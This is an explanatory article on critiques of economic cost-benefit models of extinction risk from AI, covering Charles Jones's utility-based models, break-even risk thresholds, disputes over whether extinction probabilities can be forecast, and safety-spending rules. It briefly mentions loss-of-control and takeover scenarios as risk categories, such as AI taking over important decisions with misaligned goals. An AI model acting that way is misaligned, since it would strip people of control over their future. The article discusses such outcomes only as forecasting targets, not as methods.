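# Critiques of formal cost-benefit modeling of existential AI risk

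## How an economist weighs AI growth against extinction

A formal cost-benefit model of existential AI risk compares the gains from artificial intelligence with its expected harm, in common units, to identify the best choice. Existential risk includes human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, but most of these models count only extinction. Economists have published several since 2023, when leading AI researchers were warning that the technology might one day end humanity. Critics object that nobody can measure the probabilities the models need, that the parameters contain hidden ethical choices, and that the results carry more authority than they deserve. Defenders answer that every decision about AI involves weighing risks somehow, and that building a model at least makes people write down their assumptions.

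Charles Jones, a Stanford University economist who studies long-run growth, built the best-known model. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) called his starting point the Oppenheimer question. In the film about the first atomic bomb, the physicists worry that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, return to their calculations and report that the chance is small. Jones wanted to know how small is small enough. He asked what risk of killing everyone on earth would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth from 2% a year, the American average for the past 150 years, to 10%.

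In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated that the growth from AI could be worth a one-in-three risk of extinction. This result, which drew attention, relied on logarithmic utility, one of the formulas economists most often use to turn consumption into well-being. With another equally standard formula, the risk worth taking fell to 4%. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a May 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones called the willingness to take the one-in-three gamble "the surprising thing".

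### What goes into the calculation

Economists usually judge a gamble by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that life today scores 6, a much richer life would score 10, and extinction scores 0. A gamble with a two-thirds chance of the richer life and a one-third chance of extinction has an expected utility of 10 × 2/3 + 0 × 1/3, or about 6.7. This is more than the certain 6 of life today, so the gamble is worth taking. The one-in-three result comes from these numbers, and the rest of the model is used to derive them. Scoring extinction at 0 is a convention. The result depends on how far life today is above extinction and how much further wealth could raise it.

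The scores come from a utility function, the formula that turns consumption (the goods and services a person uses in a year) into well-being. Extra consumption adds less and less as people get richer. Jones told his San Francisco audience that he had no need of a fourth flat-screen television. How fast the value drops off depends on the curvature of the function, written γ. The standard form is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

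where c is consumption, log is the natural logarithm and ū is a constant that sets how good it is to be alive at all. At γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 points however rich people already are, and well-being has no ceiling. At γ = 2 the formula becomes ū − 1/c. If today's consumption is 1, the first doubling adds half a point, the second a quarter and the third an eighth, and no amount of wealth can add more than one point in all. So for any γ above 1, ū is a ceiling. Economists also call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, because a person for whom extra money loses value quickly will turn down gambles on getting more of it.

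Jones sets the remaining parameter, ū, using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. US agencies use about that figure when they decide how safe to make a highway or how much pollution control to require. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) later used it to work out what society should pay to make AI safer. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

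Jones writes this multiple as v. For a person who consumes c, it equals

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c)

Here u(c) is the well-being from a year of life, and u′(c) is the well-being that one more unit of consumption would add. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts the value of a year of life into units of consumption, and dividing again by c gives v, the same value in years of consumption. If each extra unit of consumption always added the same well-being and ū were zero, v would be exactly 1, so a year of life would be worth only the goods consumed in it. Setting v at 6 for today's American determines ū, which is 6 under log utility, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3.

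In these models, a social planner makes the choice. The planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone to maximize total welfare. The planner adds up the well-being of all N people, now and in the future, and discounts it at a rate ρ per year, so a year of well-being counts for a little less the later it comes. A constant stream of well-being that lasts forever is then worth 1/ρ times a single year of it, which is 20 times at a discount rate of 5% and 100 times at 1%.

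### The simple model, step by step

In Jones's first model, a planner chooses only how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, so it ends at c₀ · exp(gT), where c₀ is today's level. Each year also carries an extinction risk δ, so humanity survives all T years with probability exp(−δT). With 10% growth and a 1% risk, running the AI for ten years multiplies consumption by 2.7 and leaves a 90% chance that humanity survives.

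Jones then takes time out of the problem. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, at the moment of decision, and the survivors consume the same amount forever after. T is really a measure of how intensively people use AI, and "years" is a way of picturing it. The planner maximizes

expected welfare = exp(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀ · exp(gT))

Population and the discount rate appear only in the factor N/ρ, which scales the whole sum and does not change the best T. Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series at which Jones presented an early version, highlights this in its summary of the event. The billions of lives at stake do not weigh heavily against the gamble in this set-up, because the same billions would each receive the extra consumption.

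What settles T is a comparison at the margin. One more year of AI puts a fraction δ of people's well-being at stake, so it costs δ · u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g · c · u′(c). The planner carries on while the gain exceeds the cost and stops when they are equal. Rearranged, the stopping rule is

v(c) = g/δ

The planner runs the AI until v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, equals g/δ, the growth rate divided by the annual extinction risk. Jones calls g/δ the AI benefit-cost ratio. When γ is 1 or higher, v rises as people get richer, because life gets better while additional consumption matters less. A planner who starts running the AI will therefore stop at some point.

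Jones assumes 10% growth in his worked examples. The ratio of growth to annual risk is then 10 if the risk is 1% and 5 if it is 2%.

| Curvature γ | Consumption multiplied by (δ = 1%) | Years of AI (δ = 1%) | Total extinction risk (δ = 1%) | Best choice at δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | never start |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | never start |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | never start |

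In the first row, the value of a year of life has to rise from 6 to 10. Under log utility this value is 6 + log c, where c is consumption, so log c must rise by 4. Since exp(4) is about 55, consumption has to grow 55-fold. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long is exp(−0.4), or 67%. For comparison, US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and American living standards are roughly 50 times those of the least developed countries.

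At γ = 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. Consumption reaches that level after four and a half years, and the planner then switches the AI off, having accepted a total extinction risk of 4%.

In the last column, the annual risk is 2% and the ratio is 5, but a year of life is already worth 6, so the AI's expected harm outweighs its benefit from the first day. Because Jones sets v at 6 for every γ, curvature doesn't affect whether the planner starts the AI. The planner starts it only if the annual risk is below 10%/6, or 1.67%. Below that threshold, curvature affects how long the AI runs, and the running time can change very quickly with the risk. The log-utility planner would run the AI for just under seven years at an annual risk of 1.5%, compared with 40 years at 1%.

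The table omits the planner's gains in expected well-being. Under log utility, 40 years of AI raise it from 6 to 6.7, a gain of 12%. At γ = 2, the best choice raises it only to 6.08, a gain of about 1%. Ten years of AI would leave that planner at 6.00, no better off than before, and 40 years would reduce well-being to 4.7, a loss of more than a fifth. Two planners could thus agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three risk of extinction to become 55 times richer.

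Under the stopping rule, the choice also depends on income. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption, and would want the AI switched on even at an annual risk of 2%. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of consumption and would refuse at 1%. Jones infers that people in poor countries likewise have more reason to accept the risk, because extra consumption does the most good there.

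Jones assumed both inputs rather than estimating them. He describes his two values for δ as "completely made up", and he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Growth that fast would require the number of researchers, human or artificial, to grow at least five times as quickly as it does now. Using newer simulations in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) finds that growth may well take off, but only slowly, because the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back the rest.

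All the figures in the table come from the November 2023 working paper. The 40 years, the 55-fold rise and the one-in-three risk were already in Jones's lecture that May, and SIEPR reported essentially the same result a year later, including the finding that a doubled risk means never starting. The journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. Jones revised his second, richer model between versions, so its numbers depend on the version.

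### The break-even risk

When free to decide how long the AI runs, the log-utility planner chooses a total risk of one in three, but this isn't the most risk the planner would accept. For a fixed 55-fold increase in consumption, which raises well-being from 6 to 10, the gamble is worth taking up to a risk of 1 − 6/10, or 40%. This 40% is a break-even risk, the highest extinction risk at which going ahead with AI is still worthwhile in the model. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the true risk, so people can work out the threshold first and then debate whether the real danger is above or below it.

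The γ = 2 case makes the arithmetic easy enough to do by hand. Well-being is 7 − 1/c, and today's consumption is 1. Life today therefore scores 6, unlimited consumption scores 7, and extinction scores 0. Let δ now stand for a single, once-for-all probability that AI kills everyone, and suppose that if it does not, everybody can consume without limit. Going ahead is worth (1 − δ) × 7. Holding back is worth 6. The two are equal when

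δ = 1 − 6/7 = 1/7, or 14.3%

So a planner with this utility function would refuse infinite wealth for everyone if it came with, say, a 15% chance of extinction. Because well-being has a ceiling, infinite wealth can raise it by only one point, while extinction would take away all six points people have now. Most of the tolerance for risk comes from modest gains. Doubling consumption takes well-being to 6.5 and justifies a risk of up to 7.7%, more than half the threshold for unlimited wealth, and a tenfold increase justifies 13%. Log utility has no such ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth running for unlimited consumption, an implication Jones finds unappealing.

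His richer model also includes an AI that delivers infinite consumption immediately, with the same utility function, but the break-even risk is 7.1%, half the earlier 14.3%. The earlier calculation assumed that without AI people would stay at today's level of consumption forever. This model assumes they would keep getting richer by 2% a year, as Americans have for a century and a half, so the planner has to compare two streams of well-being over time.

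Jones discounts both streams at an effective rate of 2%. Half of this reflects the lower weight on later years, adjusted for births, and half the ordinary risk of dying, which he puts at 1% a year. With AI, people enjoy 7 points a year from the start, and the discounted total is 7/0.02 = 350. Without AI, well-being after t years is 7 − exp(−0.02t): it begins at 6 and creeps up towards 7 unaided. The shortfall from 7 shrinks by 2% a year and the planner discounts it by another 2%, so over all future years it adds up to 1/0.04 = 25. Life without AI is therefore worth 350 − 25 = 325, and the break-even risk is

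δ = 1 − 325/350 = 1/14, or 7.1%

Life without AI is worth an average of 6.5 points a year, rather than the 6 assumed in the simpler calculation, because ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain from AI anyway. (The share is exactly half because the growth rate equals the effective discount rate. If the economy grew at 1% without AI, the threshold would be 9.5%.) If AI brought 10% growth instead of infinite consumption, the threshold would drop to 4.9%, because that gain would also take time to arrive.

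The simple model also leaves out growth without AI, so consumption stops growing once the planner switches the AI off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an extension and plain-language summary of Jones's work for the effective altruism community, added 2% growth after the AI stops and spread the extinction risk over time. With a nearly logarithmic utility function, the optimal time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in some other cases the planner no longer started it at all. In both models, part of the apparent benefit of AI is therefore ordinary progress that arrives sooner.

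These thresholds come from the 2023 version of the richer model. In his San Francisco talk, Jones put the acceptable one-time risk for 10% growth at about 2% when γ is 2, compared with 4.9% in the working paper. The drop is probably due to a change Houlden describes, which lets individuals discount their own future at one rate while the planner discounts future generations at another. Other choices of curvature, discounting or life expectancy can move the threshold much further.

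### Related models and their purpose

Other economists have built on the same foundations. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate it. They replace Jones's single chance event with a probability tree that branches on four questions: whether AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, whether it takes over the important decisions, whether its goals fit human flourishing, and whether it can correct those goals as circumstances change. The last branch allows for extinction after a period of prosperity. As long as well-being has a ceiling, their planner pays large sums for safety, and may prefer to do without such AI if no spending can bring the risk to zero. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, which Growiec and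 Prettner summarize, the annual risk of extinction rises with consumption and falls with the share of output that society spends on safety. People spend a larger share on safety as they grow richer and see the danger increase, so the risk may rise at first and later decline. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that delaying adoption can be the best policy when some of the harm is irreversible.

Jones writes that whether AI's growth is worth the extinction risk will depend on parameters that nobody can quantify precisely. He built his models to see which economic forces matter and how the answer changes with the assumptions. He told SIEPR that his results neither predict nor prescribe anything, and in San Francisco he called the exercise a toy model. He likewise took the one-in-three result as information about log utility and about himself. "I'm not log utility at all," he said, because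 he would never accept such odds. In the working paper, he also notes that the calculation omits, among other things, the possibility of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. He suggests that once the risk can't be reduced further, a calculation like his applies to whatever risk remains.

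## Whether the probability of extinction can be known

In Jones's simple model, the decision to run the AI at all depends on whether the annual extinction risk is 1% or 2%, and Jones made up both numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt that anyone could supply better ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic in only three ways, all of which fail for human extinction by AI: pointing to similar past cases, deriving the probability from a theory they both trust, or relying on a good forecasting record.

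Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on such forecasts, but they don't mind if academics study them or companies use them. In their view, a government that limits what people may do, for instance by restricting the release of AI models that anyone can download, owes those people a justification, and a forecaster's hunch can't serve as one.

### Past cases, theories and track records

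An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events fit reference classes less well. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, points out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build AI far more capable than humans, or lose control of it, and that most of the uncertainty is about those questions. They concede that AI extinction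 differs from the other cases in degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

A good theory can make up for missing cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can work out how frequency falls as the energy of impact rises, and extend the relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to determine how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and bring down global agriculture. Combining the two results gives a probability. This method works because the whole system is physical, whereas the unknowns with AI are future inventions and how people will govern them. Researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it matches the human brain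 and making further assumptions about how much computation a brain performs. Even a correct prediction would help estimate when such AI might arrive but not whether people could control it.

The remaining reason to trust an estimate of extinction risk would be the forecaster's track record. Some people do predict political events consistently better than others, and Tetlock calls the best of them superforecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting AI extinction. They give the example of someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction, because the forecaster's record has little bearing on aliens.

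Some critics also make a statistical argument about rare events. Suppose the true probabilities of events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and forecaster F knows and reports each one. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million danger a probability of 1%. F is the better forecaster, but an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing this in their logarithmic scores, which are based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, the observer would need about a trillion.

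G's floor, ε, is 0.01 here. Only a fraction ε of events have a true probability below the floor, and G's expected loss on those events under the logarithmic score is of the order of ε. Averaged over all events, the gap between F and G is of the order of ε², or one part in ten thousand. Individual scores vary far more by luck, with a variance of about 0.1. The noise in an average of N scores is √(0.1/N), which shrinks to the size of the gap only when N is of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, the gap is of the order of ε³, so N has to be about 1/ε⁶.

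These numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, most of which are not rare. If both answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on every event with a probability above 1%, and most of the luck would cancel out. By the same kind of arithmetic, about 100,000 questions would then be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of rare dangers undetectable. An ordinary track record would not reveal it, but a test made up only of rare events could. It's hard to see, though, where anyone would find a thousand settled questions that resemble extinction by AI, which is the same problem as the missing reference class.

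### What forecasters have said

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped set up, ran it in 2022. Over several months, 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another, with money as an incentive. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of these experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Few people changed their minds. The institute then had 22 people who disagreed about the danger work through their differences. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%.

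The best-known survey of AI researchers produced higher numbers than the tournament. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% when the question set no date, 5% when it specified the next 100 years, and 10% when it named human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. The third median should be no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way AI could end humanity, but the change in wording doubled it.

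Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked the question. The low answers came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and who had to answer in the form "1 in X".

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, listed several biases that could distort the survey's answers in his slides on Jones's safety-spending paper, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* They included framing, overconfidence and the tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. He then asked about other kinds of bias, quoting two critics. The author Nirit Weiss-Blatt says the people behind the survey are running "a well-funded panic campaign".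 Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many of the questions take the doomers' point of view. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Dietterich was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part, and declined after reading the questions. Only 15% of those invited took part, so if many other skeptics also declined, the results would over-represent worried researchers.

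Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers this charge in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, which would be surprising if questions about extinction were driving skeptics away. The median estimate was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman AI.

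This last result is good evidence that activists did not produce the 5% median. It leaves doubt about what the 5% measures, because people who can barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same median as the whole group. Grace says that the forecasts are rough and that respondents may have had outcomes other than literal extinction in mind. The choice of respondents can also matter far more than it did in her comparison. People who had chosen to attend a public event about AI risk at Harvard University answered nearly the same question, and their median fell in the 40–60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

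### Forecasts of AI progress were too slow

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but some of the shorter-term questions from the 2022 tournament now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compares the forecasts with results on 38 of the 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The same people expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

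AI researchers made similar mistakes. In autumn 2023, the survey's combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem like those of the Millennium Prize. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports a bolder forecast from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned regularly since 2025. The median member saw a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems, in a form that computers can check. OpenAI had already released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. One early solution would be weak evidence of a bad forecast, since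 a forecast of 27 years leaves room for surprises. But forecasts about AI have repeatedly erred in the same direction, by expecting progress later than it came.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that by the spring of 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. The median forecast in each group was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes on the same measure.

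In the tournament, people who did better on short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks, so the superforecasters' weaker results on AI do not show that their extinction estimates are too low. The results do weaken one piece of Narayanan and Kapoor's advice. They wrote that anyone who trusts these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, because forecasting specialists tend to beat subject experts. On the settled questions overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

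The forecasters themselves judge the risk to be higher if AI progresses faster. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, they put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, they put it at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. An expert who comes to think the second scenario is more likely should therefore raise their overall estimate.

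Such numbers can also be misreported. In 2025 the institute stated that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. Readers pointed out that the panelists had instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was closest to reality. A panelist could be certain that 23% would choose that scenario without giving it a 23% chance of happening. The institute corrected the text.

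### Replies in defense of the numbers

People give odds on wars and elections all the time, although each is unique in its details. Many still find it odd to give a probability to something that can happen only once. On one common view, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something, and a comparison can reveal it. If a planner could cancel either the danger from AI or a lottery with a 5% chance of killing everyone, and would rather cancel the lottery, then the planner thinks the risk from AI is below 5%. The choice makes sense without any past extinctions. Numbers also reveal mistakes and disagreements that words would hide. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100 has made an error. The two groups of forecasters who worked through their differences ended up more than 150-fold apart, and describing one side as worried and the other as unworried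 would not have shown the size of that gap.

The writer Scott Alexander has argued that unique events can in principle be given probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, but they object that forecasts of AI extinction are based on too little evidence. Alexander's argument doesn't answer this objection, because a person could coherently believe either 0.12% or 20%.

A stronger reply is that ignorance gives no reason to think the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published numbers are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are drawn to forecasting it. Yet they write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts are as unreliable as they say. Their answer, in a footnote about possible underestimates, is that the burden of proof lies with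 whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a political principle, and other areas of policy reverse it. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it.

Defenders also argue that refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgment. Grace writes that any decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on guesses about the future, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is right, but a decision reveals less than a number does. If the break-even risk is 4.9%, as in one of Jones's cases, a government that approves the AI acts as though the risk were below that. Its implied estimate could be 4% or one in a billion, and even the 4.9% limit follows only if the government accepts the rest of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments look for policies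 that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible. Where such policies exist, governments can adopt them without guessing the risk. These policies do not help answer Jones's question, which is whether to go ahead with the AI at all.

### Testing the break-even reply

Break-even analysis seems to avoid the dispute, because it requires knowing only whether the risk is above or below a threshold. For AI that brings 10% growth, Jones's 2023 thresholds are 4.9% at γ = 2 and 1.9% at γ = 3. The table compares the median forecasts with these thresholds.

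| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Above 1.9% (γ = 3)? | Above 4.9% (γ = 2)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics after the joint study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | no | no |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | no | no |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Death of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% | barely | no |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | yes | no |
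| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | yes | barely |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from loss of control | 10% | yes | yes |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 10% | yes | yes |
| Concerned group after the joint study | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | yes | yes |

This gives a clear answer to a planner who trusts one of the two groups. The typical superforecaster's estimate would still be below both thresholds if multiplied by four, and the concerned group's is far above both. A planner who does not know which group to believe gets no answer. The AI experts of 2022 also disagree among themselves, and the middle half of their estimates ranges from well below the lower threshold to well above the higher one.

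The forecasts are also less comparable to Jones's threshold than they appear in the table. The threshold applies to a single, one-time risk, while most of the forecasts stop at 2100. The 2023 survey question without a date fits the model's time frame better, but it counts disempowerment along with extinction. The 2026 panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe that most of humanity might survive. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for a catastrophe of that size was 12%, four times their median for extinction. If the same ratio held in 2026, the panel's 10% would correspond to an extinction risk of about 2.5%, which would move the estimate from above the threshold at γ = 2 to below it.

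Another mismatch has the opposite effect. The thresholds apply to AI powerful enough to raise growth to 10% a year, but most of the forecasts also cover futures in which no such AI appears. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 50% chance that such AI arrives by then, and sees no danger from anything weaker. The risk if such AI arrives is then 6%. The table would show this forecaster below the γ = 2 threshold, although the 6% that should be compared with it is above it.

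The threshold also depends on the assumed utility function. Under log utility, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 36%, and every group in the table would go ahead. Of the people mentioned here, only the typical member of the Harvard audience would refuse. Break-even analysis works well when all credible estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. With the two higher values of γ, these forecasts fall on both sides, so the decision requires the judgment about probability that the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

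### An unknown probability or none at all

The statement that nobody knows the risk of extinction from AI can mean either that the risk has a definite probability that nobody has worked out, or that no well-founded probability can be given. Economists call the second case Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. If an urn holds a hundred balls, some of them red, the chance of drawing a red ball is a definite number even if nobody has counted them. Extinction by AI may be different because it depends on inventions and political decisions that people have yet to make, so there may be nothing to count.

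The model still works if the probability is merely unknown. In the once-for-all version, going ahead is worth (1 − δ) times the well-being that AI would bring, so expected welfare falls linearly as δ rises and only the mean of the possible values matters. A planner who thinks that risks of 0.1% and 10% are equally likely should act as though the risk were 5.05%. The medians in the table may therefore be the wrong figures to use. In the 2023 survey, a minority gave very high answers, and the means for the three questions ran from 14% to 19%. A planner who gave every respondent equal weight would estimate a risk far above both thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the logarithmic score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their range, when the median might be closer to what they believe, but an expected-utility calculation requires the mean.

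To block the calculation, critics therefore have to show not only that the probability is unknown but also that the evidence doesn't support any particular way of averaging the estimates, such as how much weight to give superforecasters and how much to give AI researchers. The forecasting record offers considerable support for this. Estimates change with the wording of the question, months of argument changed hardly anyone's mind, and accuracy on short-term questions doesn't identify the people to trust about extinction. Critics can make this case without claiming that such a probability could never exist. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, call their argument empirical and allow that better evidence might one day change their conclusion. They want to deny governments a justification for costly restrictions, and for that it is enough that no current estimate has adequate support.

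Economists have decision rules for cases where the probability is unknown. Lashkari's slides suggest one in which the planner considers a set of probabilities and picks the action whose worst case is best. In the running example, holding back is worth 6 and AI with unlimited consumption is worth (1 − δ) × 7. If the highest risk in the set is 12%, going ahead is worth at least 6.16 and the planner accepts. If the highest is 20%, the worst case is 5.6 and the planner refuses. Lower estimates have no influence, however many forecasters hold them, so the argument becomes about who is credible enough to set the upper limit. Under this rule, poor evidence counts against building the AI because it rules out fewer high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the same poor evidence that governments should not restrict AI.

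## Whether anyone can say how much a policy lowers the risk

Even a government that knew the exact extinction risk couldn't decide how much to spend on AI safety without also knowing how far the spending would lower that risk. A 1% risk that a modest research program could halve justifies a great deal of spending, even though a 5% risk would justify none if nothing could change it.

In medicine, it is often easier to learn how much a treatment changes a risk than how large the risk is. A trial can show that a drug halves deaths even if nobody knows a particular patient's chance of dying. Nobody can run such a trial on human extinction. Even if humanity survives to 2100, people then won't know how much a safety policy lowered the risk, because they would have to compare their world with one in which the policy never happened.

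Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending depends on an estimate of how much that spending lowers the risk. Earlier models addressed whether to go ahead with AI, while this one takes AI as given and calculates what society should pay to make it less dangerous. Jones starts from a comparison with Covid-19, noting that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Lashkari replied that Covid deaths and the costs of preventing them were well defined, whereas it is less clear what an investment against AI catastrophe would consist of.

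### The spending rule

In the model, people have one period of about ten years in which to spend money on safety. At the end of it AI either kills everyone or the danger is over, so δ is here a once-for-all probability. It depends on x, the amount each person spends. Someone with income y consumes what is left, c = y − x, and chooses x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV

where V is the well-being from the rest of that person's life and β discounts it to the present. Another dollar spent on safety costs u′(c) in well-being now. It lowers the risk by −δ′(x), which is worth −δ′(x) · βV. At the best x the two are equal, and rearranging gives

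x/c = η · δ · βV / (u′(c) · c)

The responsiveness of risk to spending (η) is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The ratio of spending to consumption equals η times the risk times the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones calculates that value by dividing the usual $10 million, a disputed figure, by annual American consumption of $56,000 per person, and gets about 180 years.

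With deliberately cautious numbers, the rule gives a budget of 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of consumption. The 180 comes from figures that US agencies use, and the 1% is lower than most of the expert forecasts. Jones says only that the 0.01, the responsiveness, seems plausible. The budget is proportional to the responsiveness, so a value of 0.001 would cut the budget to 0.18% of consumption and a value of 0.1 would raise it to 18%.

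Jones also gives a quicker argument that, at $10 million a life, people should be willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Lashkari rewrote the rule to include the effectiveness of spending, so that spending per person should be about η × $100,000, where η is the percentage of the risk that 1% more spending removes. The $100,000 is therefore the right budget only if η is always one, which means that doubling the budget halves the risk. With Jones's cautious η of 0.01, the budget is $1,000, though Lashkari's slide has two question marks over that step. Jones's full model recommends about $13,800. Jones acknowledges the gap in slides from August 2025, which follow the $100,000 argument with the words "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?"

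The value of η also depends on how much people already spend. It is zero when they spend nothing, because a 1% increase from zero adds no spending. To get a budget out of the rule, Jones has to assume a whole curve for how risk falls as spending rises.

### Two guesses about effectiveness

The curve in Jones's paper can be written as

δ = δ₀ · [1 − φ + φ · (1 − ξ)^k]

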